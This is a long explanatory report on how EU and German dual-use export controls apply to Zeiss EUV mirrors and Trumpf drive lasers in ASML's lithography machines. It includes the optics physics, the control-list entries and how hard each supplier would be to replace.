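# Germany's export licensing role over Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers in EUV lithography

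## EUV machines and the licences that govern their export

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the circuit patterns of computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including the processors and memory that run artificial intelligence. ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines. Two German firms supply core parts. Zeiss, an optics company, makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, a maker of lasers and machine tools, makes the carbon dioxide laser that drives the light source (the drive laser). Exporting an EUV machine from the European Union requires a government licence. ASML gets its licence from the Dutch state, while German exporters apply to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). How much say BAFA has over a Dutch machine with German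 parts is an open question.

### What a lithography machine does

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip from many layers, one after another. ASML's *Strategic report*, the opening part of its annual report for 2025, describes the cycle. The fab lays a material on a silicon disc, the wafer, and coats the material with a light-sensitive film. The lithography machine then projects light through or off a master pattern (the mask, or reticle) and shrinks the image onto the film. Baking and developing fix the pattern, reactive gases etch away the surplus material, and the fab begins the next layer. Making a finished chip can take six months and hundreds of steps.

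How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k1 is a factor that engineers can reduce by tuning the optics and the process. To print smaller structures, a manufacturer must shorten the wavelength, increase the numerical aperture or reduce k1.

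EUV lithography improves resolution by using light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced form of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, immersion DUV, uses light of 193 nanometres, about fourteen times the EUV wavelength. EUV's gain in resolution is much smaller than fourteenfold, because immersion DUV puts a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which gives it a larger aperture than EUV mirrors have. ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, and its newer "High-NA" machines have one of 0.55, which makes the smallest structure 40 percent smaller at the same k1.

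Immersion DUV machines can print some of the same patterns as EUV machines if a fab splits a dense layer over several exposures, each with its own mask. This adds steps and chances of error, whereas EUV prints such a layer in one exposure. For these layers, EUV's advantage is in cost and yield, so a government that wants to slow another country's chip industry has reason to consider restricting immersion DUV as well. Even in chips that need EUV, DUV machines print most of the layers.

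### Why ASML is the only seller

ASML calls itself the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems, and the news site Silicon Canals reports that no other company sells production-ready machines. Developing them took ASML about two decades. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the company started its EUV programme in 1997 and a year later formed a European research consortium with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, a supplier of light sources. In 2001 ASML paid about $1.6 billion for Silicon Valley Group, the last lithography maker in the United States, according to Winston's history of the company on Substack. By 2012 the development costs had exceeded ASML's revenue. Its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, took a 23 percent stake for €3.85 billion and committed another €1.38 billion to research, although the machine did not yet work. The first system for high-volume production shipped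 in 2018.

A newcomer would have to repeat that work, probably without the money of the three biggest buyers, and find suppliers. When a team from Zeiss, Trumpf and the Fraunhofer research institute won the German Future Prize, ZEISS (2020) recalled that the partners had to develop practically the whole exposure technology from scratch. More than 2,000 patents now cover it. A prize announcement is not a neutral source, but the absence of a second seller after so many years also suggests that the technology is hard to reproduce.

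EUV machines brought ASML €11.6 billion in 2025, 48 percent of its revenue from systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Silicon Canals puts the price of a High-NA machine at roughly €350 million.

### One machine, from Oberkochen to Icheon

ASML's EXE:5200B, a High-NA EUV machine first shipped in April 2025, uses projection optics from Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of Zeiss, in Oberkochen, southern Germany. Its drive laser comes from Trumpf in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. The laser's pulses turn droplets of tin into a plasma that emits EUV light.

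ASML makes other parts in the United States. In Wilton, Connecticut, it builds the "top module", which holds and handles the reticle, and ships it to Veldhoven. Its San Diego factory makes refill modules for the EUV light source, according to ASML's *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*. ASML's approximately 5,100 outside suppliers account for roughly 80 percent of its bill of materials.

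ASML assembles the complete machine in Veldhoven. An EUV system has roughly 100,000 parts and modules, is about the size of a bus and needs three transport aircraft for delivery, according to figures WIoT Group published with an interview of ASML's Sander Hofman. Intel bought the first EXE:5200B. Another went to memory maker SK hynix's M16 fab in Icheon, South Korea, where it had to be reassembled. For as long as a machine runs, the fab depends on repair, calibration, spare parts, software updates and technical help. ASML estimates that 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past thirty years are still in use.

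On this route the German parts cross a border twice, first from Germany to the Netherlands by themselves and later from the Netherlands to Korea inside a machine. The law treats the two crossings very differently.

### Licences, lists and catch-alls

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to particular recipients abroad. The basic EU law on the subject, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), uses the term "authorisation". An individual licence lets one exporter supply one end user in a country outside the EU, while a global licence lets one exporter send a type of goods to several users or countries. Both normally last up to two years, and an exporter seeking an individual licence must generally supply a statement of what the goods are for. A general licence is a standing permission for any exporter that meets its conditions. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export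 controls*, the main EU general licence covers ten countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. It does not cover South Korea or Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place.

The regulation covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A lithography machine qualifies because the chips it prints can go into a telephone or a missile. Besides physical shipments, exports include emailing controlled software to a customer outside the EU or describing controlled technology to them over the telephone.

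Most licence requirements come from a control list, which in the EU is Annex I of the regulation. The list defines items by their technical characteristics, so an item that meets a definition needs a licence to leave the EU, but one just below a threshold does not. EUV machines are on the list. Its entries follow agreements among exporting states, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. The arrangement's electronics category mentions EUV by name, according to the Optics.org report *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020).

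The regulation also has a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items based on their use. An authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that it may be used for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them; for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo; or to repair or complete military goods that left an EU country illegally. Military end use includes the use of production equipment, and components for it, to make military goods. An exporter who knows of any of these uses must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. Sixteen member states have done so, Belgium only in part, but Germany and the Netherlands have not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures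 adopted by Member States* (2026).

Goods that require a licence can still be exported if the licence is granted. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU countries authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and reported 487 denials, worth €0.2 billion. Equipment for making and testing semiconductors made up 9 percent of the value under individual and general licences. The figures probably understate the effect of the controls, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply. But they show that the decision on each application matters as much as the control list.

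### Who writes the list and who grants the licence

The European Commission updates Annex I, which binds every member state directly. Its amendments must follow what the member states have accepted in the international regimes. In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding items that those regimes had failed to control because of delays in their decision-making.

A member state may control items before the EU does by putting them on a national list for reasons of public security. Other member states may then rely on that list to require a licence in individual cases. The Netherlands used national controls for immersion DUV machines. In November 2025 the EU added several of the Dutch controls to its common list, so an exporter anywhere in the Union now needs a licence for such a machine. This changed nothing for ASML, which already needed a Dutch licence.

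The national authority where the exporter is based, rather than the EU, grants or refuses the licences. The exporter is generally the company that holds the contract with the foreign customer and has the power to send the goods. In Germany the authority is BAFA, in Eschborn near Frankfurt. In the Netherlands, the foreign ministry in The Hague and a customs office in Groningen fill this role. Each country's authorities weigh its international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk that the goods end up with someone else. They can also suspend or revoke a licence they have granted. A licence is valid throughout the EU, so an exporter with a Dutch licence does not also need a German one.

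Other governments can influence some licensing decisions. If the goods are in a second member state when the exporter applies, the licensing authority must in most cases consult that state, and is bound by any objection it makes within ten working days. A member state that sees its essential security interests at risk can also ask another to refuse or withdraw a licence. The talks that follow last at most ten working days and are not binding. The Dutch government therefore makes the final decision on exporting an ASML machine located in Veldhoven, and it has used this power to keep EUV machines from China.

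### Controls on machines and controls on parts

A system-level control requires a licence to export the complete machine. Under the EU's new rule on immersion DUV, for example, ASML needs permission to send the whole lithography system out of the Union.

Under a component-level control, a part needs a licence even when it is exported on its own. Germany's national list includes such controls in its entry on quantum computers. The entry's first paragraph covers complete computers, starting with those that have at least 34 working quantum bits, or qubits, and a sufficiently low error rate. The next paragraphs cover qubit chips and control components "specially designed" for such computers. A German firm therefore needs a licence to sell one of these chips to a laboratory in Singapore, even if the firm has never built a quantum computer.

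As this entry shows, one rule can control both a machine and its components. An entry that adds "specially designed components" to the machine it describes also controls those parts. Otherwise, a part is uncontrolled unless another entry or the catch-all covers it. For a state that makes parts but no machines, the wording on components matters most.

### The German parts on their way to Veldhoven

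With a few exceptions, even a listed part needs a licence only when it leaves the EU. For most dual-use items shipped from one member state to another (an intra-EU transfer), the seller only has to note in the contract, invoice or dispatch papers that the goods are subject to control if they leave the EU. Especially sensitive items, such as stealth technology, are listed separately in Annex IV and need a licence within the EU too. National law can also require one in some narrow cases.

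Brexit showed that licensing requirements depend on whether goods leave the EU. Until the end of 2020, a German company could send most dual-use goods to Britain as a transfer within the EU. BAFA told exporters that from 1 January 2021 the same delivery would count as an export and could need a licence. If ASML assembled its machines in Britain, every controlled part from Germany would need an authorisation, even if only a general one.

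ASML builds its EUV machines in Veldhoven and cannot make them without the mirrors that Carl Zeiss SMT produces in Oberkochen. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports, citing ASML's annual report, that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can produce. Yet Zeiss normally does not have to apply to BAFA for a licence to send mirrors to Veldhoven, so BAFA has no application to refuse. The mirrors leave the EU later, inside ASML's machines and under a Dutch licence.

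## What Zeiss and Trumpf supply and how replaceable it is

Zeiss is reputed to be the only firm that can make the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and Trumpf the only one that can make the carbon dioxide drive laser. Germany's leverage depends on how accurate this is, because refusing an export licence for a part hurts ASML only until it can buy that part elsewhere. As a matter of physics, printing chips with EUV light requires mirrors of this kind, but a carbon dioxide laser is only one of several ways to produce the light.

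### Why EUV light needs mirrors in a vacuum

A photon of EUV light carries about 92 electronvolts of energy, roughly fourteen times as much as a photon in an immersion DUV machine. That is enough to knock electrons out of almost any atom, so nearly every material absorbs EUV light. A glass lens one micrometre thick or a few millimetres of air would stop almost all of it. EUV machines therefore steer the light with mirrors, inside a vacuum chamber that contains only a little hydrogen to keep the surfaces clean.

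An ordinary polished mirror would not work either. Light reflects where the refractive index changes, and at 13.5 nanometres every material has an index close to 1, the value for empty space. Where molybdenum (index about 0.92) meets silicon (about 1.00), less than 0.2 percent of the light's energy is reflected, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the wave's height. EUV mirrors therefore stack many such boundaries so that the reflections return in step and their wave heights add up. With 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, a mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light. More pairs would add little, because hardly any light gets that deep.

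The reflections return in step when the trip down through one pair of layers and back adds exactly one wavelength to the path. This is the Bragg condition:

2 × d × cos θ = λ

Here d is the thickness of one pair of layers (the layer period), and θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the mirror. For light that arrives head-on, cos θ is 1, so d is half the wavelength, or 6.75 nanometres. The average refractive index inside the stack is about 0.97, which stretches the wavelength slightly and raises d to 6.75/0.97, or 6.96 nanometres. Molybdenum takes up a little under 3 nanometres of that and silicon a little over 4.

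The coating needs a thicker period for light that arrives at a slant, about 7.1 nanometres at 10 degrees. Since light strikes different parts of a curved mirror at different angles, the coating's thickness has to vary across the surface by amounts smaller than an atom. All the mirrors in a machine must also reflect the same wavelength best, or each will absorb light that the others reflect.

### Ten mirrors and 3 percent of the light

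Even a good multilayer mirror loses 30 percent of the light, and the losses multiply. After ten mirrors with a reflectivity of 70 percent, the share of the light that remains is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

or about 3 percent. The rest turns into heat, most of it in the first few mirrors. ASML does not disclose the true figure for its machines, according to heise's *EUV Lithography*.

Small differences in coating quality therefore have a large effect on how much light reaches the wafer. If each mirror reflected 71 percent of the light instead of 70, about 15 percent more would reach the wafer. If a rival's mirrors reflected 67 percent, three percentage points less than Zeiss's, the wafer would get about a third less light, and the machine would need longer exposures or a stronger source.

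### An error of 0.2 nanometres

The mirrors must also have almost exactly the right shape. A bump on one of them makes part of the light wave arrive early, which blurs the image. Opticians often use the Maréchal criterion, which allows the wavefront a root-mean-square deviation from its ideal shape of at most one fourteenth of the wavelength. At that limit, the centre of a focused spot still has about 80 percent of its ideal brightness.

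Six mirrors form the image in a standard EUV machine. The error that each may have follows in three steps:

- The whole system may have an error of 13.5 ÷ 14 = 0.96 nanometres.
- If the errors of the six mirrors are independent, they add as squares, so each mirror may contribute 0.96 ÷ √6 = 0.39 nanometres.
- Light travels to the surface and back, so a bump changes the path by twice its height. The surface itself may be off by 0.39 ÷ 2, or about 0.2 nanometres.

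That is roughly the diameter of an atom, averaged over a mirror that may be wider than a dinner plate. Lithography optics must be even more precise, because 80 percent brightness is too low a standard for printing billions of identical transistors.

The same calculation shows why experience with DUV lenses is not enough. The wavelength of DUV light is fourteen times that of EUV light. A bump on a glass surface in air also shifts the wave by only about half the bump's height, while a bump on a mirror shifts it by twice the height. For the same number of surfaces, a DUV lens can therefore tolerate errors about fifty times as large.

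### Polishing, coating and measuring

Makers of such mirrors start with a block of glass or glass-ceramic that hardly expands when it warms. They grind and polish it, measure the surface, correct the remaining errors with a fine ion beam and measure again. Then they deposit the molybdenum and silicon in a vacuum, layer by layer. The polishing has to limit both shallow errors across the whole mirror, which distort the image, and atomic-scale roughness, which scatters light and lowers the reflectivity. The Fraunhofer institute in Jena, which shared the German Future Prize with the two companies, was an important research partner for the coatings, according to ZEISS.

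Measurement may be the hardest part to copy. A manufacturer can correct only the errors it can measure, and no adequate instrument existed for the High-NA mirrors. Zeiss and ASML developed one in parallel with the optics, according to Zeiss's Peter Kürz in Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*. He calls it the most complex machine Zeiss has ever produced. It weighs 150 tons and tests the mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. Tom's Hardware puts the chamber's size at 5 by 10 metres and the number of parts at over 100,000. A rival would have to build a similar machine before it could tell whether its first mirror was good enough.

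High-NA optics are larger than standard EUV optics because their wider aperture gathers a wider cone of light. The projection system, which casts the image onto the wafer, contains more than 40,000 parts and weighs about 12 tons, around seven times as much as the standard one. The illumination system, which shapes the light before it reaches the mask, adds another 25,000 parts and 6 tons. Single mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms, ten times as much as standard EUV mirrors, and Zeiss works on each for months. ZEISS (2024) says the new optics will fit three times as many transistors on the same area. Most of that gain comes from the wider aperture, which makes structures 40 percent smaller in both directions, so that about 2.8 times as many fit.

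### From laser pulse to EUV light

The drive laser heats tin into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. This plasma emits 13.5-nanometre light at useful strength, which no lamp does.

A small carbon dioxide laser, called the seed, produces each pulse and sets its timing and shape. The pulse then passes through a chain of amplifiers. In each one, an electric discharge energizes carbon dioxide gas, and the pulse picks up some of that energy. Trumpf states that its system raises the power from a few watts to 40 kilowatts, a more than 10,000-fold increase. Trumpf has not always made the seed itself. Access Laser provided high-precision sources for Trumpf's amplifiers, according to *EUV laser amplifier system*, a photo caption on Optics.org.

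A generator shoots 50,000 droplets of tin per second through a vacuum chamber, and the laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pre-pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, a wider and thinner target for the main pulse, which turns it into plasma. The plasma emits EUV light in all directions. A large curved mirror, the collector, catches part of this light and focuses it on the entrance to the illumination system. Zeiss also makes the collector, which has the same kind of multilayer coating as the other mirrors, so the light source depends on both Zeiss and Trumpf. Tin splatter can dirty the chamber, which was one reason EUV took years to become ready for production, according to heise. The chamber is now modular so that technicians can clean it.

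The published figures allow an estimate of the energy involved. If 40 kilowatts of laser power goes into 50,000 droplets per second, each droplet receives

40,000 W ÷ 50,000 per second = 0.8 joules

which is about the energy needed to lift an apple 80 centimetres. ASML's latest production machines have EUV sources of 600 watts, according to TechSpot. Each droplet therefore yields about 0.012 joules of usable EUV light, or 1.5 percent of the laser energy. The ratio is rough, since Trumpf's figure and TechSpot's may belong to different generations of the machine. Source power normally means the power after the collector, so nine of the ten mirrors in the earlier example are still to come, and they would reduce 600 watts to about 24. The mask and other losses take more. A laser of 40 kilowatts thus ends up delivering a couple of dozen watts to the wafer at best.

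A more powerful EUV source exposes wafers faster. In February 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that ASML had demonstrated a 1,000-watt source. Each second, it fires three laser pulses at each of 100,000 tin droplets. Each droplet yields 0.010 joules of EUV light, slightly less than before, so the gain comes from the number of droplets. At 0.8 joules of laser energy per droplet, the source would need 80 kilowatts of laser power, although better shaping of the tin may reduce that. ASML will therefore need stronger or more efficient lasers as well as better mirrors.

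Accounts differ on whether the three-pulse sequence is new. TechSpot describes the second shaping pulse as new in the 1,000-watt source, but 3DTested reports that existing machines already fire two pulses at a wavelength of 1 micrometre before the main pulse at 10 micrometres. A carbon dioxide laser emits at about 10 micrometres, so the 1-micrometre pulses would have to come from a different type of laser. A country that wanted to control the "drive laser" would have to specify whether the term covers one laser or two.

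### What ASML builds itself

Trumpf supplies one part of the light source, the high-power laser that feeds the vacuum vessel. ASML designed the source and develops much of it through Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego that it bought in 2013. ASML is responsible for the droplet generator, the vessel and the controls that make each laser pulse hit a droplet. It tested the 1,000-watt source at a research facility in San Diego in 2025. Because the work is split this way, the United States has its own claim on the light source, and ASML has some of the knowledge of what the laser must do.

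TRUMPF (2025) describes a new EUV laser that has more than 450,000 individual parts and weighs over 20 tons. That is several times the 100,000 "parts and modules" usually given for an entire EUV machine, so the two counts must use different units. Trumpf planned to start series production and make the first deliveries to ASML in 2026.

### Zeiss as sole supplier

The best evidence of how hard Zeiss is to replace comes from the risk section of ASML's annual report, where a listed company has legal reasons to be careful. ASML calls Carl Zeiss SMT its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators, collectors and other critical optical components. It writes that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss SMT ended the relationship or could not produce for a prolonged period. The dependence covers DUV as well as EUV, so a stop at Zeiss would also affect immersion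 DUV machines, of which ASML sold 131 in 2025, whereas a stop at Trumpf would affect only EUV.

ASML (2025) adds in its accounts that Zeiss SMT can make these optics only in limited numbers and only with its facilities in Oberkochen and Wetzlar, both in Germany. If the German government restricted their export, Zeiss could not simply supply ASML from a plant in another country.

Zeiss also depends on ASML, the only customer for its complete sets of lithography optics (optical columns). ASML bought goods and services worth €4.41 billion from the Zeiss SMT group in 2025, a third more than two years earlier. The group's total sales were €4.99 billion, so ASML accounted for nearly 90%, though the two figures cover periods three months apart. A German export ban that kept optics from ASML would take away most of the revenue of Zeiss SMT, one of Germany's most successful technology companies.

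Apart from China's own attempts, the obvious candidates to make the mirrors are Canon and Nikon, the two Japanese companies that make DUV lithography machines. Both know how to produce very precise optics, and both have signed patent cross-licences with ASML and Zeiss. Canon signed in 2007, in an agreement that involved no transfer of technology (ASML, 2007). Nikon signed in 2019 to end a worldwide patent dispute (Klos, 2019). These agreements may not cover every later EUV patent, but neither company sells an EUV machine, which suggests that unpatented know-how, equipment and money matter more than patent licences.

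### ASML's 24.9 percent

ASML has invested in Zeiss as well as contracting with it. In November 2016 ASML agreed to take a minority stake and promised about €220 million for research on High-NA optics and about €540 million for equipment and the supply chain (ASML 2016). On 29 June 2017 it acquired 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT Holding, which owns all of Carl Zeiss SMT. The holding company's parent is Carl Zeiss AG, which belongs to the Carl Zeiss Foundation.

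The stake gives ASML influence but not control. ASML states that it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the holding's results. Zeiss SMT therefore remains a German company under German management, and it would be the exporter if it sold mirrors abroad itself.

ASML and Carl Zeiss SMT describe their 2021 agreement as an "exclusive strategic cooperation" under the motto "Two Companies – One Business". A committee with three members from each company decides jointly on product plans and long-term capacity. If the committee cannot agree on a requirement, one representative from each company has three months to settle the matter, and the companies drop the requirement if they fail. If one company lacks the money to meet a requirement, the other must offer funding on request, but the first may decline it. ASML can therefore pay for a new Zeiss factory but cannot require Zeiss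 to build one, and Zeiss owns any buildings and equipment that ASML finances.

Under this arrangement, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans at the end of 2025 and had received another €1.19 billion in advance payments. Since May 2025, new loans for factories and equipment have carried no interest. The loans are further evidence that ASML sees no alternative to Zeiss, because a company with a second source of mirrors would have little reason to lend on such terms.

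### Zeiss's capacity in 2026

For now, ASML's problem is getting enough optics from Zeiss to meet its production plans. ASML recorded sales of 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2026 that capacity would rise by about 30 percent in 2027, from roughly 65 machines in 2026, and that the company was considering another 30 percent increase in 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Each machine has six projection mirrors, so Zeiss would have to deliver more than 500 for the 2027 machines, compared with 264 for those sold in 2025.

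On 24 July 2026, ZEISS (2026) announced that it was adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work in Oberkochen and building a new factory in Wetzlar. It did not say how much this would increase output. Staff moved into a building with offices that month, four years after the groundbreaking, and other buildings will open in stages. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) presents the expansion as an attempt to relieve a critical constraint on ASML.

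A Zeiss executive told Bloomberg that the company could meet demand and expand further if necessary (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). Van Gerven is less sure, noting that the mirrors take months to make, that production does not scale easily and that Zeiss has delayed EUV machines before. ASML wants to cut the time it takes to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, but more floor space does not shorten the months of work on each mirror.

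The expansion makes Zeiss less likely to be a bottleneck but no easier to replace. Zeiss has announced new capacity for lithography optics only in the two towns where it already makes them. The expansion also shows that even Zeiss, with trained staff, working designs and a customer that lends to it without interest, needs four years or more to add a substantial amount of space.

### Trumpf as sole supplier

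The evidence that Trumpf is irreplaceable comes mostly from Trumpf and its partners. In ZEISS's *Deutscher Zukunftspreis 2020* (2020), a press release on the prize nomination, Trumpf's technology chief Peter Leibinger said that only Trumpf could build the lasers needed for EUV lithography. Elsewhere, the release makes the weaker claim that there is "no economical alternative" to the laser, which leaves room for an alternative that costs more or works less well. Trumpf also describes its partnership with ASML as exclusive, but does not explain whether this binds Trumpf, ASML or both.

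ASML does not confirm the claim for Trumpf as it does for Zeiss, and it names only Zeiss SMT in its warning about the end of its business. It says that it buys many parts from a single supplier, and that a second source often makes no economic sense for EUV parts, which are complex and unusual. Trumpf's laser fits that description. But ASML also cites a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence", which suggests that for some parts it buys from one firm while making sure that another has the skill to step in. It is unclear whether the drive laser is one of these parts. Zeiss SMT Holding is the only associated company in ASML's accounts, so ASML has no comparable stake in Trumpf.

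Trumpf has had rivals. Leibinger credited the European partnership with beating competitors from Japan and the United States, whom he did not name. In Japan, the light-source maker Gigaphoton built prototype EUV sources in the 2010s with carbon dioxide laser amplifiers from Mitsubishi Electric. Like Trumpf, Mitsubishi Electric makes carbon dioxide lasers for cutting metal, and Trumpf says its EUV system builds on a continuously running laser of this kind. So the basic technology exists outside Germany, and one Japanese group has already adapted it for use on tin droplets.

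A prototype is a long way from a laser that can run day and night in a fab. No Japanese drive laser has entered a production EUV machine, and because ASML is the only seller of those machines, rivals have had nowhere to gain experience. Trumpf can draw on more than 40 years of research and over 20 years of work with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*). These are Trumpf's own figures, but such a lead would be hard to make up quickly.

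EUV light can also be made without a carbon dioxide laser. Early experimental machines used an electric discharge, and particle accelerators can produce it too. Neither has replaced the laser in volume production, and switching would require ASML to redesign the source. Still, the laser could in principle be replaced, whereas an EUV machine needs mirrors however it makes its light.

### How long a replacement would take

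A newcomer is unlikely to produce a replacement for Zeiss's EUV mirrors in much less than a decade, judging by the High-NA programme. Zeiss is the world's most experienced maker of EUV optics and had ASML's money, yet about eight years passed between the two companies' main financing agreement in November 2016 and ASML's first sales of High-NA machines, two of them, in 2024. High-NA required larger mirrors than any before, while a newcomer could aim for the existing standard. But the newcomer would first have to find the people and build the measuring equipment.

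The time needed to replace Trumpf's laser is harder to estimate. Trumpf reported the first successful test of its new model in October 2025 and planned series production for the following year, but it did not say how long the design had taken, and it already knew ASML's requirements in detail. Another maker of carbon dioxide lasers would have to match the power, pulse shape and reliability. ASML would then have to test the laser with its own source and persuade chipmakers to accept it. Several years seems a reasonable guess, with a wide margin either way. ASML's knowledge of the source would help, as would the Japanese work.

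The sole-supplier claim is therefore stronger for Zeiss than for Trumpf. ASML's accounts and billions of euros in loans support Zeiss's position, and no known technology avoids the need for its optics. Trumpf is probably the only firm that can deliver a suitable drive laser today, but a determined buyer with enough money could plausibly find or create another supplier. Losing either part would stop ASML from completing new EUV machines once its stocks ran out, so the difference hardly matters to a German government thinking in months. Over five to ten years, however, only the optics look like a lasting source of leverage.

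## When a Zeiss or Trumpf part needs a German licence

Being the sole supplier of a part gives Germany leverage only if the exporter needs the government's permission to sell it. Complete EUV mirrors and drive lasers clearly need a licence to leave the EU, although the EU's control list names neither. The list covers the mirrors through a phrase about components of lithography machines, and the lasers through a power threshold for all carbon dioxide lasers. Whether spare parts, older lenses and repair know-how need a licence depends on the list's exact wording.

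### From the EU regulation to the German export list

If a customer outside the EU ordered a laser from Trumpf, the company's export staff would first check Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, because Article 3 requires a licence to export anything listed there. The annex fills about 250 pages, and each entry has a code. The first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics or 6 for sensors and lasers. The letter gives the kind of item: A for equipment and components, B for testing and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Entry 3B001 therefore covers equipment for making electronics, and 6A005 covers lasers.

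If nothing in Annex I fits, the staff turn to German law. The Foreign Trade Act (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz) makes foreign trade free in principle but lets the government restrict it to protect, among other things, Germany's essential security interests. The Foreign Trade Ordinance (Außenwirtschaftsverordnung) contains the restrictions. Its annex includes the national export list, which has one section for weapons and another, Section B, for dual-use goods that Germany controls in addition to those on the EU list. Goods in either section need an export licence under § 8 of the ordinance.

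The government can add to Section B within days. It published a package of additions on 22 July 2024, and they took effect the next day. The chancellor sent them to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, only on 30 August, according to the covering letter of the 21st amendment to the ordinance, *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2024).

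In urgent cases, the economy ministry can act faster by issuing an order under § 6 of the Act. Together with the foreign and finance ministries, it can restrict a single transaction this way even if the goods are on no list. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into an ordinance. EU law limits Germany's use of this power because trade with non-EU countries is mostly an EU responsibility.

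### Mirrors as components of a lithography machine

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole of Annex I on 15 November 2025. In that version, entry 3B001 covers equipment for manufacturing semiconductors and "specially designed components and accessories" for it. Its sub-entry 3B001.f.1.a covers machines that project patterns onto wafers using light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV machines, at 13.5 nanometres. A mirror that Zeiss polishes and coats for one of these machines is a specially designed component, so it needs a licence even when it is exported separately.

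Two notes elsewhere in the annex support this reading and indicate that the drafters meant 3B001 to cover lithography mirrors. A note in entry 6A004, which covers optical mirrors, refers readers to 3B001 for mirrors specially designed for lithography equipment. A second note does the same for aspheric optics, whose surfaces are not spherical.

The annex describes the molybdenum and silicon coating of EUV optics only in sub-entry 3B001.j, which covers mask blanks, the coated plates from which mask makers produce EUV masks. Someone who searched the annex for "molybdenum and silicon" would find the blanks and might wrongly conclude that the machine's mirrors are not controlled.

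The EU list does not define "specially designed". This hardly matters for a projection mirror, which has no other use, but it matters a great deal for small parts. A temperature sensor from a catalogue does not become a specially designed component when it is installed in an EUV machine. A bracket that fits only one Zeiss mirror mount is harder to classify because it is a component of a component. An exporter in doubt can ask BAFA for a formal opinion on whether an item is on the list.

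A buyer could not easily avoid the licence requirement by ordering the same mirror for an observatory, because entry 6A004.e covers aspheric optics for any purpose if they are more than 400 millimetres across, have a surface roughness below one nanometre and hardly expand when they warm. The entry exempts optics with a long focal length relative to their width, so a few large mirrors would be exempt, but a strongly curved one of EUV quality would not.

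### The drive laser and its power

For carbon dioxide lasers, entry 6A005.d.3 sets limits that depend on how the laser runs:

- A continuously running laser is on the list if its output exceeds 15 kilowatts.
- A laser with pulses longer than 10 microseconds is on the list if its average output exceeds 10 kilowatts or its peak output exceeds 100 kilowatts.
- A laser with pulses of 10 microseconds or less is on the list if a single pulse carries more than 5 joules or the average output exceeds 2.5 kilowatts.

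An EUV drive laser fires short pulses, so the third limit applies. Its pulses, at 0.8 joules per droplet, are well below the 5-joule limit, but its average output of about 40 kilowatts is 16 times the 2.5-kilowatt limit. It would also exceed the average-power limit in the other two cases, so it would be on the list whatever its pulse length.

These limits apply whatever the laser is used for, so Trumpf would need a licence for a laser of this power even if the customer wanted it for welding. For excimer lasers, which produce the light in DUV machines, a note in the list refers exporters to 3B001 if the laser is specially designed for lithography, but there is no such note for carbon dioxide lasers. A drive laser probably fits both the laser entry and 3B001. Both require a licence, so Trumpf's choice between them affects the paperwork more than the outcome.

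The choice can determine whether some parts of the laser need a licence at all. Entry 6A005 covers mirrors and other optical components specially designed for lasers on the list, as well as mirrors with cooling channels just under the surface. It therefore covers a mirror that guides the beam from one amplifier to the next. The electrical generator that powers an amplifier is not an optical component, and a seed laser of a few watts is far below the power limits. These parts need a licence only if they count as specially designed components of the lithography machine under 3B001, which is a plausible reading of the text but not the only possible one.

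If an EUV source uses a separate laser at a wavelength of about 1 micrometre for its first, weaker pulses, that laser falls under other limits again. For pulses between 1 nanosecond and 1 microsecond long and a tightly focusable beam, the list generally covers an average output above 150 watts. At 50,000 pulses per second this corresponds to

150 W ÷ 50,000 per second = 0.003 joules

per pulse, less than half a percent of the energy in a main pulse. More efficient lasers reach the list at 100 watts. So even a modest pre-pulse laser may need its own licence.

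### What the EU added in November 2025

The November 2025 list hardly changed the controls on EUV mirrors and drive lasers, for which exporters already needed a licence. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, an entry-by-entry guide without legal force, shows no change to the wording on components in 3B001 or to the limits for carbon dioxide lasers.

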